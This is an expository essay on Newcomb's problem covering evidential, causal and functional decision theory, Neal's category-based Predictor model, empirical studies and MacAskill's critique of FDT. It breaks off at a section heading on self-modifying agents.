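# Newcomb's Problem When Agents Can Change Themselves: How Predictors Fail and How They Exploit

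## Newcomb's problem and the ways a predictor can work

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A Predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

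| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But the Predictor is usually right, so most agents end up in the top left or bottom right cell, where one-boxers do far better than two-boxers. Nozick found that people split almost evenly over what to do, and many on each side thought the other side was silly.

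The order of events matters, and Neal (2026) sets it out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The Predictor first examines the agent to gather data about it. The Predictor then makes a forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent then deliberates for as long as it likes, and may change its mind. Neal insists on time for thought after the filling because earlier thinking might causally influence the forecast. Yudkowsky (2010) uses the same fact in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent that can irrevocably bind itself to one-boxing before the examination causes the million to appear by doing so, and every decision theory approves of this. The dispute concerns an agent that reaches the boxes without such a commitment.

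The problem also assumes that the agent knows the rules, cares only about the money, and plays once. The Predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the forecast is right given the agent's choice. Neal usually assumes R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

### How the decision theories value the two options

The main decision theories all rank options by expected payoff, but they differ on which facts the agent should hold fixed when it imagines making each choice.

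Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) writes this value as E[U | D = d], the expected payoff U conditional on the decision D being d. Suppose R = 0.9. An agent that one-boxes has a 90 percent chance of finding the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. An agent that two-boxes has a 10 percent chance of finding the million in addition to the sure thousand, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes.

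This result requires a Predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong about people, and EDT agents would certainly take one box, since they would compare $600,000 for one-boxing with $401,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so it rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one. One-boxing also becomes the best strategy at 0.55 in the experiments of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), where a Predictor reads the policy of a learning agent.

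Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. It calculates expected utility by intervening on the act, E[U | do(D = d)], instead of conditioning on it. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets the act to a value, updates whatever is causally downstream, and leaves everything else unchanged. The choice does not affect the contents of the opaque box, so the agent's probability p that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of p and does not depend on R, so a CDT agent two-boxes however accurate the Predictor is. Nozick pictured a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind and who hopes you take both boxes, whatever she sees.

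A CDT agent doesn't overestimate its payoff. If it knows that R is 0.9 and that it is going to two-box, it sets p at 0.1 and expects $101,000, the same figure the EDT calculation gives. But it believes that one-boxing would have brought $100,000.

Functional decision theory (FDT) moves the intervention further back. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, ask the agent to regard its choice as the output of a decision procedure, a mathematical function that may also be at work somewhere else, for instance inside the Predictor's model of the agent. The agent then picks the output that would be best wherever the procedure runs. Their illustration is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it has the place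 in FDT that causal dependence has in CDT. If the forecast comes from a good model of the agent's procedure, then imagining a different output means imagining a different forecast as well. They work the example at 99 percent accuracy and get $990,000 for one-boxing against $11,000 for two-boxing. (For the parallel EDT calculation their paper prints $999,000, a slip for $990,000.)

| Theory, at R = 0.9 | What varies with the imagined choice | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
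|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Whatever the choice is evidence about | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, for an agent that expects to two-box | Only the effects of the act | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| FDT, if the forecast models the agent's procedure | Whatever depends on the procedure's output | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The condition in the last row matters because a correlation alone does not count as subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the Predictor with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent following the simplest version of EDT refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decisions. Nobody has a general method for telling which things in the world do depend on an agent's decision procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps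 the largest open problem for their theory.

The forerunner of FDT is timeless decision theory (TDT), from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which already treated the decision as the output of an abstract computation. A close relative is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet, and evaluates that policy without first updating on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as updateless too, but warn that the lack of formal definitions makes UDT and FDT hard to compare. Updatelessness makes no difference in the standard problem, where the agent observes nothing about the forecast before it chooses, but it starts to matter once the agent can see into the box.

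Two-boxers often complain that the Predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the payout depends on the choice, regardless of the decision theory behind it.

### What the Predictor examines

Much of the literature gives little detail about how the Predictor works. In Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, it is a superintelligence from another galaxy. But for an agent that can alter itself, the mechanism is the most important thing to know. A prediction made in advance must be based on something other than the choice itself, and the agent needs to know what connects the prediction to the choice.

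The most ordinary method uses statistics on similar people. The Predictor notes a few facts about the agent and bases the prediction on how people with the same characteristics chose in the past. Neal argues that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could do this with present technology and comfortably exceed an accuracy of 0.5005. The Predictor studies the agent's reference class in depth but never examines the agent's own reasoning. The prediction is therefore linked to the agent's choice only through whatever makes members of that class choose alike, perhaps a shared education or the same books, and only if the agent is typical of the class in that respect.

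A Predictor can also inspect the agent's brain or program and work out what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a researcher who has obtained an artificial agent's source code and can foresee its reactions in simple situations. Whether the agent is typical no longer matters, but the Predictor must have read the brain or program correctly, and the same brain or program must still be making the choice. Neal doubts that data on a person's brain would allow near-perfect forecasts without simulating the thoughts that follow, since an old memory may surface during deliberation or a pencil may break in the middle of a calculation. With programs, the obvious worry is that someone will edit the code after the Predictor reads it. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better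 by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They think such programs should cooperate, but they grant that if someone can change one program's code after the copying and before the play, CDT is right to have that program defect.

The most demanding mechanism is simulation, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1979. The Predictor builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the situation, and watches what it does. The copy must start in the same state as the agent and receive the same inputs, so the Predictor has to reproduce the room as well as the person. Neal thinks that an accuracy like 0.9999 would require this kind of simulation, and he doubts that it is possible for human beings. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, and some people's choices may depend on tiny details.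 Programs on digital computers can be copied exactly, because engineers design the machines to permit it. If the program deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the Predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and have a perfect forecast before the original begins. If the program receives a video feed from outside, the forecast is no longer guaranteed to be correct. Simulation also raises the awkward question of how the agent can tell that it is not the copy.

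*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) sorts Predictors by whether their evidence is a cause or an effect of a person's decision theory. Age, sex and education may influence which decision theory a person follows, while eye movements, body language and neural activity may result from it. If something external changes the person's decision theory, a Predictor who watches eye movements may detect the change and stay accurate. A Predictor who knows only age and education will make the same forecast as before, which may no longer be accurate.

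### Accuracy over a population and accuracy for one agent

Suppose the Predictor has been right nine times in ten. An outside observer can check that rate against the records, separately for the people who one-boxed and the people who two-boxed. The agent making the choice needs something stronger, which Neal calls condition (k): given everything the agent knows, the probability that the forecast is correct must still equal the Predictor's reliability, R, whichever option the agent takes. If C is a correct forecast, A1 is one-boxing, A2 is two-boxing, and B is the agent's total knowledge, the condition is Pr(C | A1 & B) = Pr(C | A2 & B) = R. B includes everything the agent knows about itself, such as that it hated its decision theory course, was leaning towards one box a minute ago, and has just thought of what seems a clever new argument for taking two.

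A good record does not settle whether the condition holds. A Predictor that was always right about nine agents in ten and always wrong about the tenth would score 90 percent, and an agent with some reason to think itself unusual may suspect that it is the tenth. Neal observes that this suspicion is harder to keep up against a record of 99.99 percent. That seems right for someone who merely feels a little odd, but it is less persuasive for an agent that has just done something no earlier participant could do, such as rewriting its own code after the examination. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the agent watches a thousand correct forecasts about "people like you", and the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the agent is to those people.

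Condition (k) can also fail because the agent knows too much about the prediction method. Suppose the agent learns that the Predictor gives the million to a random 30 percent of people in the agent's category, whatever they choose. This knowledge screens off the choice from the prediction, so choosing gives the agent no further evidence about what is in the box. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is now worth $300,000 and two-boxing $301,000, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, even though the Predictor may be as accurate overall as before. Neal responds that such a case is not a Newcomb problem at all, which is a reasonable way to use the name, but the agent still has to choose between one box and two.

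An EDT agent should therefore one-box if its probability of getting the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability of getting it given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. When both accuracies equal R, that difference is 2R − 1, which gives the threshold of R = 0.5005.

### What the assumption of a perfect Predictor leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares, like many others, ignore all this by setting R to 1 in their diagnosis of CDT. In their example, a CDT agent leaves an "absolutely perfect predictor" with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if it had taken one box, the agent replies that it would have left with nothing, because the box was empty. By stipulation, however, nobody who one-boxes leaves with nothing. The agent has weighed its options by imagining that a perfect Predictor makes a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the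 flaw in CDT. A causal theorist can answer that CDT is meant to hold the past fixed, and that the agent never believed the mistake would occur.

Whichever side of that exchange is right, stipulating perfect accuracy removes two of the four cells in the payoff table, and with them any question of how an agent might end up in one. An accuracy of 1 means that the forecast matches the act for every design the agent could have and every change it could undergo between examination and choice. None of the mechanisms above supports so broad a claim without further conditions. For example, a Predictor may read a program flawlessly at noon and still be wrong about its choice at one o'clock if the program rewrites itself at half past twelve.

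Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect Predictor "for simplicity" and point out that a programmer who can foresee an agent's choice with 90 percent accuracy is enough to create the conflict. The case against CDT therefore works with an imperfect Predictor, provided the 90 percent accuracy applies to the agent in question. Neal excludes perfect prediction (R = 1) from his analysis because he cannot see how such a Predictor is possible, or how a participant could be certain of having met one. In a variant with two transparent boxes, assuming a perfect Predictor can even lead to a contradiction. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the Predictor puts in the million exactly when it expects one-boxing, an agent that one-boxes only when the million is missing will make every prediction wrong.

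What the agent should do therefore depends on whether the link holds between the thing the Predictor examined and the agent that chooses, and on who gains if it breaks. In the standard problem, a break can help or hurt the agent. An agent that the Predictor expected to one-box gets $1,001,000, the highest possible payoff, if it takes both boxes. An agent that the Predictor expected to two-box gets nothing if it takes only the opaque box. The Predictor itself has no stake in the outcome. Once it can demand or charge money, the agent may lose money because the link holds, and a break may protect it.

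To quantify the second question, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, and compares the average payoffs, assuming a Predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT, each person gains the $1,000 in the transparent box and loses, on average, Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so CDT pays more when Δ is below 0.001. The same ratio appears in the EDT calculation, but there it applies to a correlation, while here it applies to an effect on the forecast. If the forecasts depend only on age and schooling, Δ is zero and CDT pays $1,000 more per person, however accurate the Predictor was before the change. If the forecast always changes with the decision theory, Δ is 1 and EDT pays $999,000 more per person.

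## A predictor that sorts people into categories

A Predictor that relies on age and schooling will not notice when people change how they decide, but it is the easiest kind to build. Neal models it in detail because he wants a Newcomb problem that somebody could stage today. His model also lets readers work out which knowledge connects an agent's choice to the contents of the box and which breaks that connection.

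### The model and its two accuracies

Neal's Predictor divides the population into K non-overlapping categories. Category i holds a share wᵢ of the population, and a proportion qᵢ of its members would take only the opaque box. For each member of category i, the Predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability pᵢ. It can make the same prediction for everyone in a category, by setting pᵢ to 0 or 1, or it can randomise. The Predictor knows the w's, has good estimates of the q's, and chooses the p's.

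It has two accuracies to look after, one for people who take one box and one for people who take two:

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

The first fraction divides the share of the population that one-boxes and is predicted to one-box by the share that one-boxes. The second does the same for two-boxing. In the standard problem, both must equal R.

In Neal's worked example, 80 percent of people belong to a first category in which 5 percent one-box, and 20 percent belong to a second in which 55 percent do. One-boxers are therefore 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 of the population, and two-boxers are 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85. The obvious method is to forecast the majority choice in each category, two-boxing in the first and one-boxing in the second. Its accuracy is R₁ = 0.11 / 0.15 = 0.733 for one-boxers and R₂ = 0.76 / 0.85 = 0.894 for two-boxers. To make the two equal, the Predictor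 forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9 percent of the first category as well as for everyone in the second. Both accuracies are then 0.770, the highest value they can share.

Equality lowers overall accuracy, from 87 percent of people under the majority method to 77 percent under the randomised one. But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a Predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would be right 85 percent of the time and would leave every opaque box empty.

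Equal accuracy for both choices can even require forecasts that look perverse. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 percent one-box, and nobody else one-boxes. The best Predictor that is equally accurate for both choices forecasts one-boxing for 94 percent of that category, although most people in it will take both boxes. Its accuracy is then 0.94 for each choice.

To find the q's, the Predictor has to stage fake Newcomb problems for a sample of people, with bribed witnesses to vouch for a record it does not yet have. It can't just ask people what they would do, because their answers to a hypothetical problem are a poor guide to what they would do with real money at stake. How the sample behaves may depend on the accuracy the Predictor claims. If the resulting q's don't allow that accuracy, the Predictor tries again with a new sample and a lower claim, until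 it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Neal admits that there might be no such value above 0.5005, though he thinks that unlikely. The number of categories is a smaller problem. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations, but a statistical model in which traits interact only in pairs needs just 231 parameters.

### What the agent knows about its own category

Suppose first that the agent knows which category it belongs to and what the Predictor does with that category. In the example, the million is there with probability 0.139 for the first category and with certainty for the second. These probabilities don't depend on how many boxes the agent takes, because once the category and the rule are known, the choice gives no further evidence about the forecast. An EDT agent in the first category therefore compares an expected $139,000 for one box with $140,000 for two, and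 in the second category it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. In both cases it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

Now let the agent know all the w's, q's and p's but not its own category. That would be hard to arrange if the Predictor sorted people by age or height, and easy if it sorted them by brain volume or a gene variant. The agent starts with a 0.2 chance of belonging to the second category. Taking one box raises that chance to 0.11 / 0.15 = 0.733, because one-boxers mostly come from there, and taking two lowers it to 0.09 / 0.85 = 0.106. The chance of finding the million is then:

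- after one-boxing, 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770
- after two-boxing, 0.106 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

The link between the agent's choice and the prediction is fully restored, so EDT now values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000. The link holds even if the agent knows everything about the Predictor's method, as long as the agent cannot tell how the method applies to itself.

Most people would be somewhere in between. They might know their category and how large each category is, but have little idea how its members choose or what the Predictor does with them. For an agent in that position, its own choice is a small piece of evidence about how others in its category choose. Neal shows that if the categories are equally large and the agent has the same prior opinions about each, it should believe the forecast is correct with probability exactly R. If the categories differ in size,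 the probability can differ from R. For example, when R is 0.7, the categories contain 80 and 20 percent of people, and the agent starts with no view about how either category chooses, it should put the probability at 0.717 if it belongs to the larger category and 0.631 if it belongs to the smaller.

Strong prior opinions distort this further. In the most lopsided case Neal computes, a member of the smaller category should think the forecast correct with probability 0.769 after one-boxing and 0.287 after two-boxing. He does not count this as a proper Newcomb problem, because the two figures are too far from R and from each other. An EDT agent would still take one box, because its chance of the million is 0.769 if it one-boxes and 0.713 if it two-boxes, and with these prizes a gap of 0.001 is enough. Partial knowledge weakens the link between choice and prediction a good deal without changing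 the EDT agent's choice. That choice changes only if the agent knows almost exactly what the Predictor does with people like the agent.

### Cassandra and the untypical contestant

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story in which a contestant has that knowledge, though they meant it to make a different point. A game show employs an oracle, Cassandra, who interviews contestants beforehand and is right 99 percent of the time. The first contestant, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and goes home with $1,000, muttering that taking one box would have left her with nothing.

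The joke is at her expense, but Neal points out that she is right. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she knows from her friends' jeering how philosophy students choose. She can work out that the box is empty before she touches it, and an EDT agent in her place would also take the $1,000.

Neal then repairs the story by supposing that the student has only just begun her studies, used to be a military intelligence officer, and has never heard her classmates' opinions. If she thinks of herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of how philosophy students choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. If she thinks her earlier career sets her apart, the evidence is weaker. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting the few who come from military intelligence.

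Neal represents an agent's private knowledge by a second set of categories, which the agent knows about but the Predictor does not use, such as having read Nozick's paper or having developed a headache while thinking. If R is 0.7 and the Predictor uses two equal categories, an agent with a private trait that only a fifth of people share should put the probability of a correct forecast at 0.562. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $562,000 and two-boxing $439,000. A vague sense of being different therefore doesn't justify an EDT agent in taking both boxes. The agent would need some reason to think that the Predictor's data are nearly worthless in its own case.

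Viger and colleagues use the story to introduce an argument for one-boxing. They say a rational person's beliefs, intentions and choices fit together over time, so the psychological make-up Cassandra detects in the interview also helps to produce the choice on stage. This makes it a common cause of the choice and the box's contents. They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to abandon it will hit the ball badly. For the same reason, they deny that a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

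The comparison with a swing works only if Cassandra has learned enough about how the contestant is disposed to choose. An interview might reveal this, but a single question about her degree does not, because a philosophy student firmly disposed to one-box would also have answered "philosophy" and found the box empty.

### The tickle defence

The standard defence of EDT against the smoking lesion also relies on screening off. Nearly everyone thinks the simplest kind of EDT agent is wrong to give up smoking in this case. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and that the agent can feel this desire, the "tickle", before it decides. Once the agent has noticed the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence that it has the lesion, so it may as well smoke.

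The smoker learns from the tickle which category she is in before she chooses, as the philosophy student did from the single interview question. After that, neither one's choice is further evidence of her category. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, accepts that someone who feels the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem, much as Neal says that the student is not in a real Newcomb problem.

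The tickle defence requires the common cause to work through something the agent can observe in itself. This makes it hard to apply to Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money and has the same beliefs about the set-up, so whatever separates one-boxers from two-boxers must lie in how they reason. Neal constructs a version of the smoking lesion problem with the same feature. Everyone in it wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. The lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. The decision is the lesion's first symptom, so the agent has no tickle to notice beforehand, and an EDT agent seems bound to abstain.

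Ahmed and Ellery Eells, another philosopher who developed EDT's defence, both considered a lesion of this kind and dismissed it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice of decision theory makes no difference. Eells argued that rational people would all use the same rule, with or without the lesion. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. He answers Eells by pointing to the literature on Newcomb's problem, in which careful people have disagreed about the right rule for decades. The reply to Eells is persuasive, because a Predictor that sorts people into categories depends on this disagreement. If all participants reasoned alike, every category would have the same q and sorting people would be useless.

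### When people change and the Predictor does not

The Predictor's forecasts depend on its latest count, so they can become less accurate if people change afterwards. An extension of the two-category example, which is not in Neal's paper, illustrates this. Suppose the Predictor has settled on its randomised rule, and some members of the second category then learn of it. They realise that their boxes are full and switch to taking both, until the proportion of one-boxers in the category has fallen from 0.55 to 0.25. The Predictor keeps using the same rule.

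The switchers make up 6 percent of the population. The Predictor was right about all of them before they switched and is now wrong about all of them, so its overall accuracy falls from 0.77 to 0.71. Each switcher gets $1,001,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it would have got by taking one box. A newcomer who looked up the record would see accuracies of about 0.62 for one-boxers and 0.72 for two-boxers. If the newcomer followed EDT and didn't know the rule or its own category, it would still take one box.

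Whether a new count would end this depends on the Predictor's rule. A Predictor that went by the majority would now leave every box in the second category empty, including those of the members who still one-box. One that aimed for the highest equal accuracy would keep filling all of them, and would also fill about 22 percent of the boxes in the first category, for an R of about 0.65. Either way, the switchers who have already chosen keep their money. They changed after the Predictor had gathered its data, and the traits it sorts them by stayed the same. An agent that changed one of those traits before the examination would instead cause a different forecast.

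Switching from one box to two is the simplest way for a change in the agent to break the link, but it earns each person just the $1,000 in the transparent box. Only people whom the Predictor expected to one-box also get the million. A member of the first category who switched from two boxes to one would lose $1,000.

### What people do when they face such a Predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave Newcomb's problem to 40 people who had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They told the subjects that a program from MIT had analysed those answers and predicted their final choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 or nothing. They also told the subjects that, so far, 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. On these figures,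 the expected value is 230 points for taking only the second box and 62.5 for taking both. Of the 40 subjects, 65 percent took only the second box and the rest took both.

There was no program, but when Shafir and Tversky looked back over the data, they found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures must overstate the rule's accuracy, because the pair chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Even so, the result gives some support to his belief that ordinary data could raise a Predictor's accuracy well above 0.5005.

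The experiment is weaker evidence about how people think a rational agent should choose. The stakes were around a dollar, and nobody thought for long. Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people who are uncertain about a settled fact act as though they could still influence it. They had seen similar behavior in the prisoner's dilemmas, where some people cooperated when they did not know the other player's move but defected once they knew it, whichever move it was. Ahmed has suggested that the subjects thought the program was reading their initial inclinations. If so, they could feel the tickle, and taking both boxes would have been the right choice under EDT. Neal sees little reason to think that they understood the program that way.

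In a much larger set of experiments, participants had to guess how accurate the Predictor was. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a sure $1 together with a box that held $3 or nothing, and falsely told some of them that an AI system had predicted their choice. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took one box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were between 42 and 45 percent for the AI and about 15 percent for the random device.

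Naito and Shirado describe the shift as a move towards evidential reasoning, but the numbers fit that description only loosely. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favours taking one box only if the Predictor's accuracy is above two thirds, and participants in the AI conditions estimated it at about 62 percent on average. At that accuracy, the expected value is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both. Some participants no doubt thought the Predictor was more accurate, but one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ reliably in the accuracy they reported. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the Predictor is not enough to explain one-boxing, and that one-boxers also tend to act as they expect themselves to.

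Their last study resembles the switchers' case in reverse. For five rounds, with feedback after each, the supposed AI always forecast one-boxing for some people and two-boxing for others. People in the second group gradually shifted toward two-boxing, though 31 percent still took one box in the final round. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, even though the forecasts stayed the same.

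### Neal's case for taking both boxes, and the evidential reply

Neal thinks an agent facing this kind of Predictor should take both boxes, whatever it knows about its category. He doesn't expect to persuade one-boxers merely by repeating that the contents are fixed, so he starts with an easier case, which he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. Here the Predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. If most people would one-box, it fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it fills no one's. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, say 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which.

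An agent that finds both proportions equally likely, and considers itself typical, will treat its own choice as a sample of one. After taking one box, it should assign the 80 percent proportion a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. After taking two, it should assign it a probability of 0.2. So EDT values one box at $800,000 and two boxes at $201,000. But everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers in any given population leave with exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers' usual challenge to two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", therefore fails here. A defender of EDT can still say that people in one-boxing towns do better than people in two-boxing towns, but no participant can choose which kind of town she lives in.

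Sorting people into several categories brings the taunt back, since one-boxers now really are richer on average. The two-category example, with the randomised rule, gives these payoffs:

| | Average payoff for one-boxers | Average payoff for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Whole population | $770,000 | $231,000 |

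Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers within each category. They do far worse overall only because most of them belong to the category whose boxes the Predictor usually leaves empty. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. When it appears in data on a medical treatment, the usual advice is to compare patients within each group if the treatment cannot affect which group a patient belongs to. That condition holds here too, because an agent's choice of boxes cannot affect its category.

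In real life the agent would have only a vague idea of the groups. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in diet, religion, reading and family ties, and a Predictor who achieves an accuracy of 0.8 by some unknown means, perhaps from library records or bowling scores. Such facts might be connected with people's choices in countless ways. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whichever of these is true, so Neal thinks it is also right for someone who does not know which is true. He suspects that people miss this because they cannot picture all the possible causal stories, whereas the smoking lesion problem has only two, one in which the person has the lesion and one in which they do not.

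The philosopher John Pollock tried to illustrate the point with a hypothetical test. Suppose the forecasts depend on which variant of a single gene an agent has, and after the boxes are filled, the agent can pay $500 to learn its variant. It will then take both boxes whatever the result. Paying for the test seems foolish because the result won't change the agent's choice, and it seems just as foolish for the agent to take only one box because it hasn't taken the test.

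Ahmed replies that the agent faces two different problems, because its choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test. One act can be rational before the agent learns the result and another afterwards. This is odd only if we assume that only causal connections matter, which is the point in dispute. The reply seems a sound defence of EDT's consistency, since EDT tells an agent to respond to evidence and the test changes the evidence.

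Neal argues that if the lesion affects the decision rule, an EDT agent would pay to learn whether it had the lesion and then smoke regardless, which he finds plainly irrational. Whether EDT gives this advice depends on what paying is a sign of. In Newcomb's problem with R at 0.8, suppose paying for the test is as good a sign of a full box as one-boxing is, because both are what EDT agents do. Then the agent pays, because paying and taking both boxes is worth $800,500, while one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000. If paying is no sign of anything and half of all boxes are full, paying is worth only $500,500. The agent would then turn down even a free test, because taking it would make its one-boxing uninformative. Both results will look strange to a causal theorist, but neither is inconsistent, and neither gives someone who accepts EDT's basic idea a new reason to give it up.

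### Where FDT changes its advice

An FDT agent one-boxes when the prediction depends on the output of its own decision procedure. A tally of other people's past choices does not seem to depend on that output. William MacAskill bases an objection on this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the Predictor knows only a person's nationality. This Predictor runs nothing like the person's algorithm, so FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, an FDT agent two-boxes in most Newcomb problems, although one-boxing was supposed to be FDT's great attraction.

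Several readers who commented on the essay accepted the conclusion. They pointed out that one-boxing does not make an English person Scottish, and said that two-boxing is correct. Abram Demski, who researches theories of this family, suggested in his comments that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor works. That may be true of people's first reactions, but those reactions are a doubtful guide. Neal, a critic of FDT, also gives different advice for different mechanisms, and recommends taking one box when the Predictor simulates the agent's thoughts.

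MacAskill's second objection is that no sharp line separates the two kinds of mechanism. Suppose a physical condition S inclines people to one-box and also, by a purely physical route, leads to money in the box. FDT treats S like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. But if an agent looks at S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in, this looks like prediction, and an FDT agent would presumably take one box. There are many intermediate cases, in which the agent only dimly understands what it is doing. S itself could also become more complicated in tiny steps until it amounts to a Predictor. FDT's advice must flip at some step, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that such a small physical change could matter so much.

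The most common reply was that all decision theories have jumps. One commenter gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels: as the price of the more expensive one gradually falls, at some point the traveller suddenly switches to it. Demski made the same point about CDT, whose advice can change abruptly when an agent's uncertainty about the causal structure shifts slightly.

As it stands, this does not quite answer the objection. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which side of the line the traveller falls on. In MacAskill's series, two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the flip, and just after it one-boxing may be better by several hundred thousand dollars. The relative value of the options therefore jumps along with the choice. To remove that jump, dependence on the agent's procedure would have to come in degrees.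 Let d be the amount by which the probability of a one-boxing forecast would rise if the procedure's output were one box instead of two. One-boxing is then better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which passes smoothly through zero at d = 0.001. An agent that is unsure whether a mechanism counts as a model of its procedure can get the same smooth transition from its uncertainty, though MacAskill would say that this does not settle what the agent is unsure about.

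Demski's comments sketch how a statistical Predictor could fall partway along such a scale. Suppose a tenth of all Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is why they choose as they do. If one of them imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the whole tenth choosing differently with her. If the Predictor goes by the majority, a fall of ten points would change its forecast for Neal's second category, where 55 percent one-box, but a rise of ten points would not change it for the first, where 5 percent do. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the problem of which this is a part, how many other people's choices an agent should imagine changing along with its own, and until someone solves it nobody can calculate d for a real population.

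## An agent that rewrites itself before or after it is examined

The people who switched to two boxes in the category example changed only their choice. A program that can edit its own source code can replace the procedure that makes the choice, before or after the Predictor examines it.

### What the change is worth

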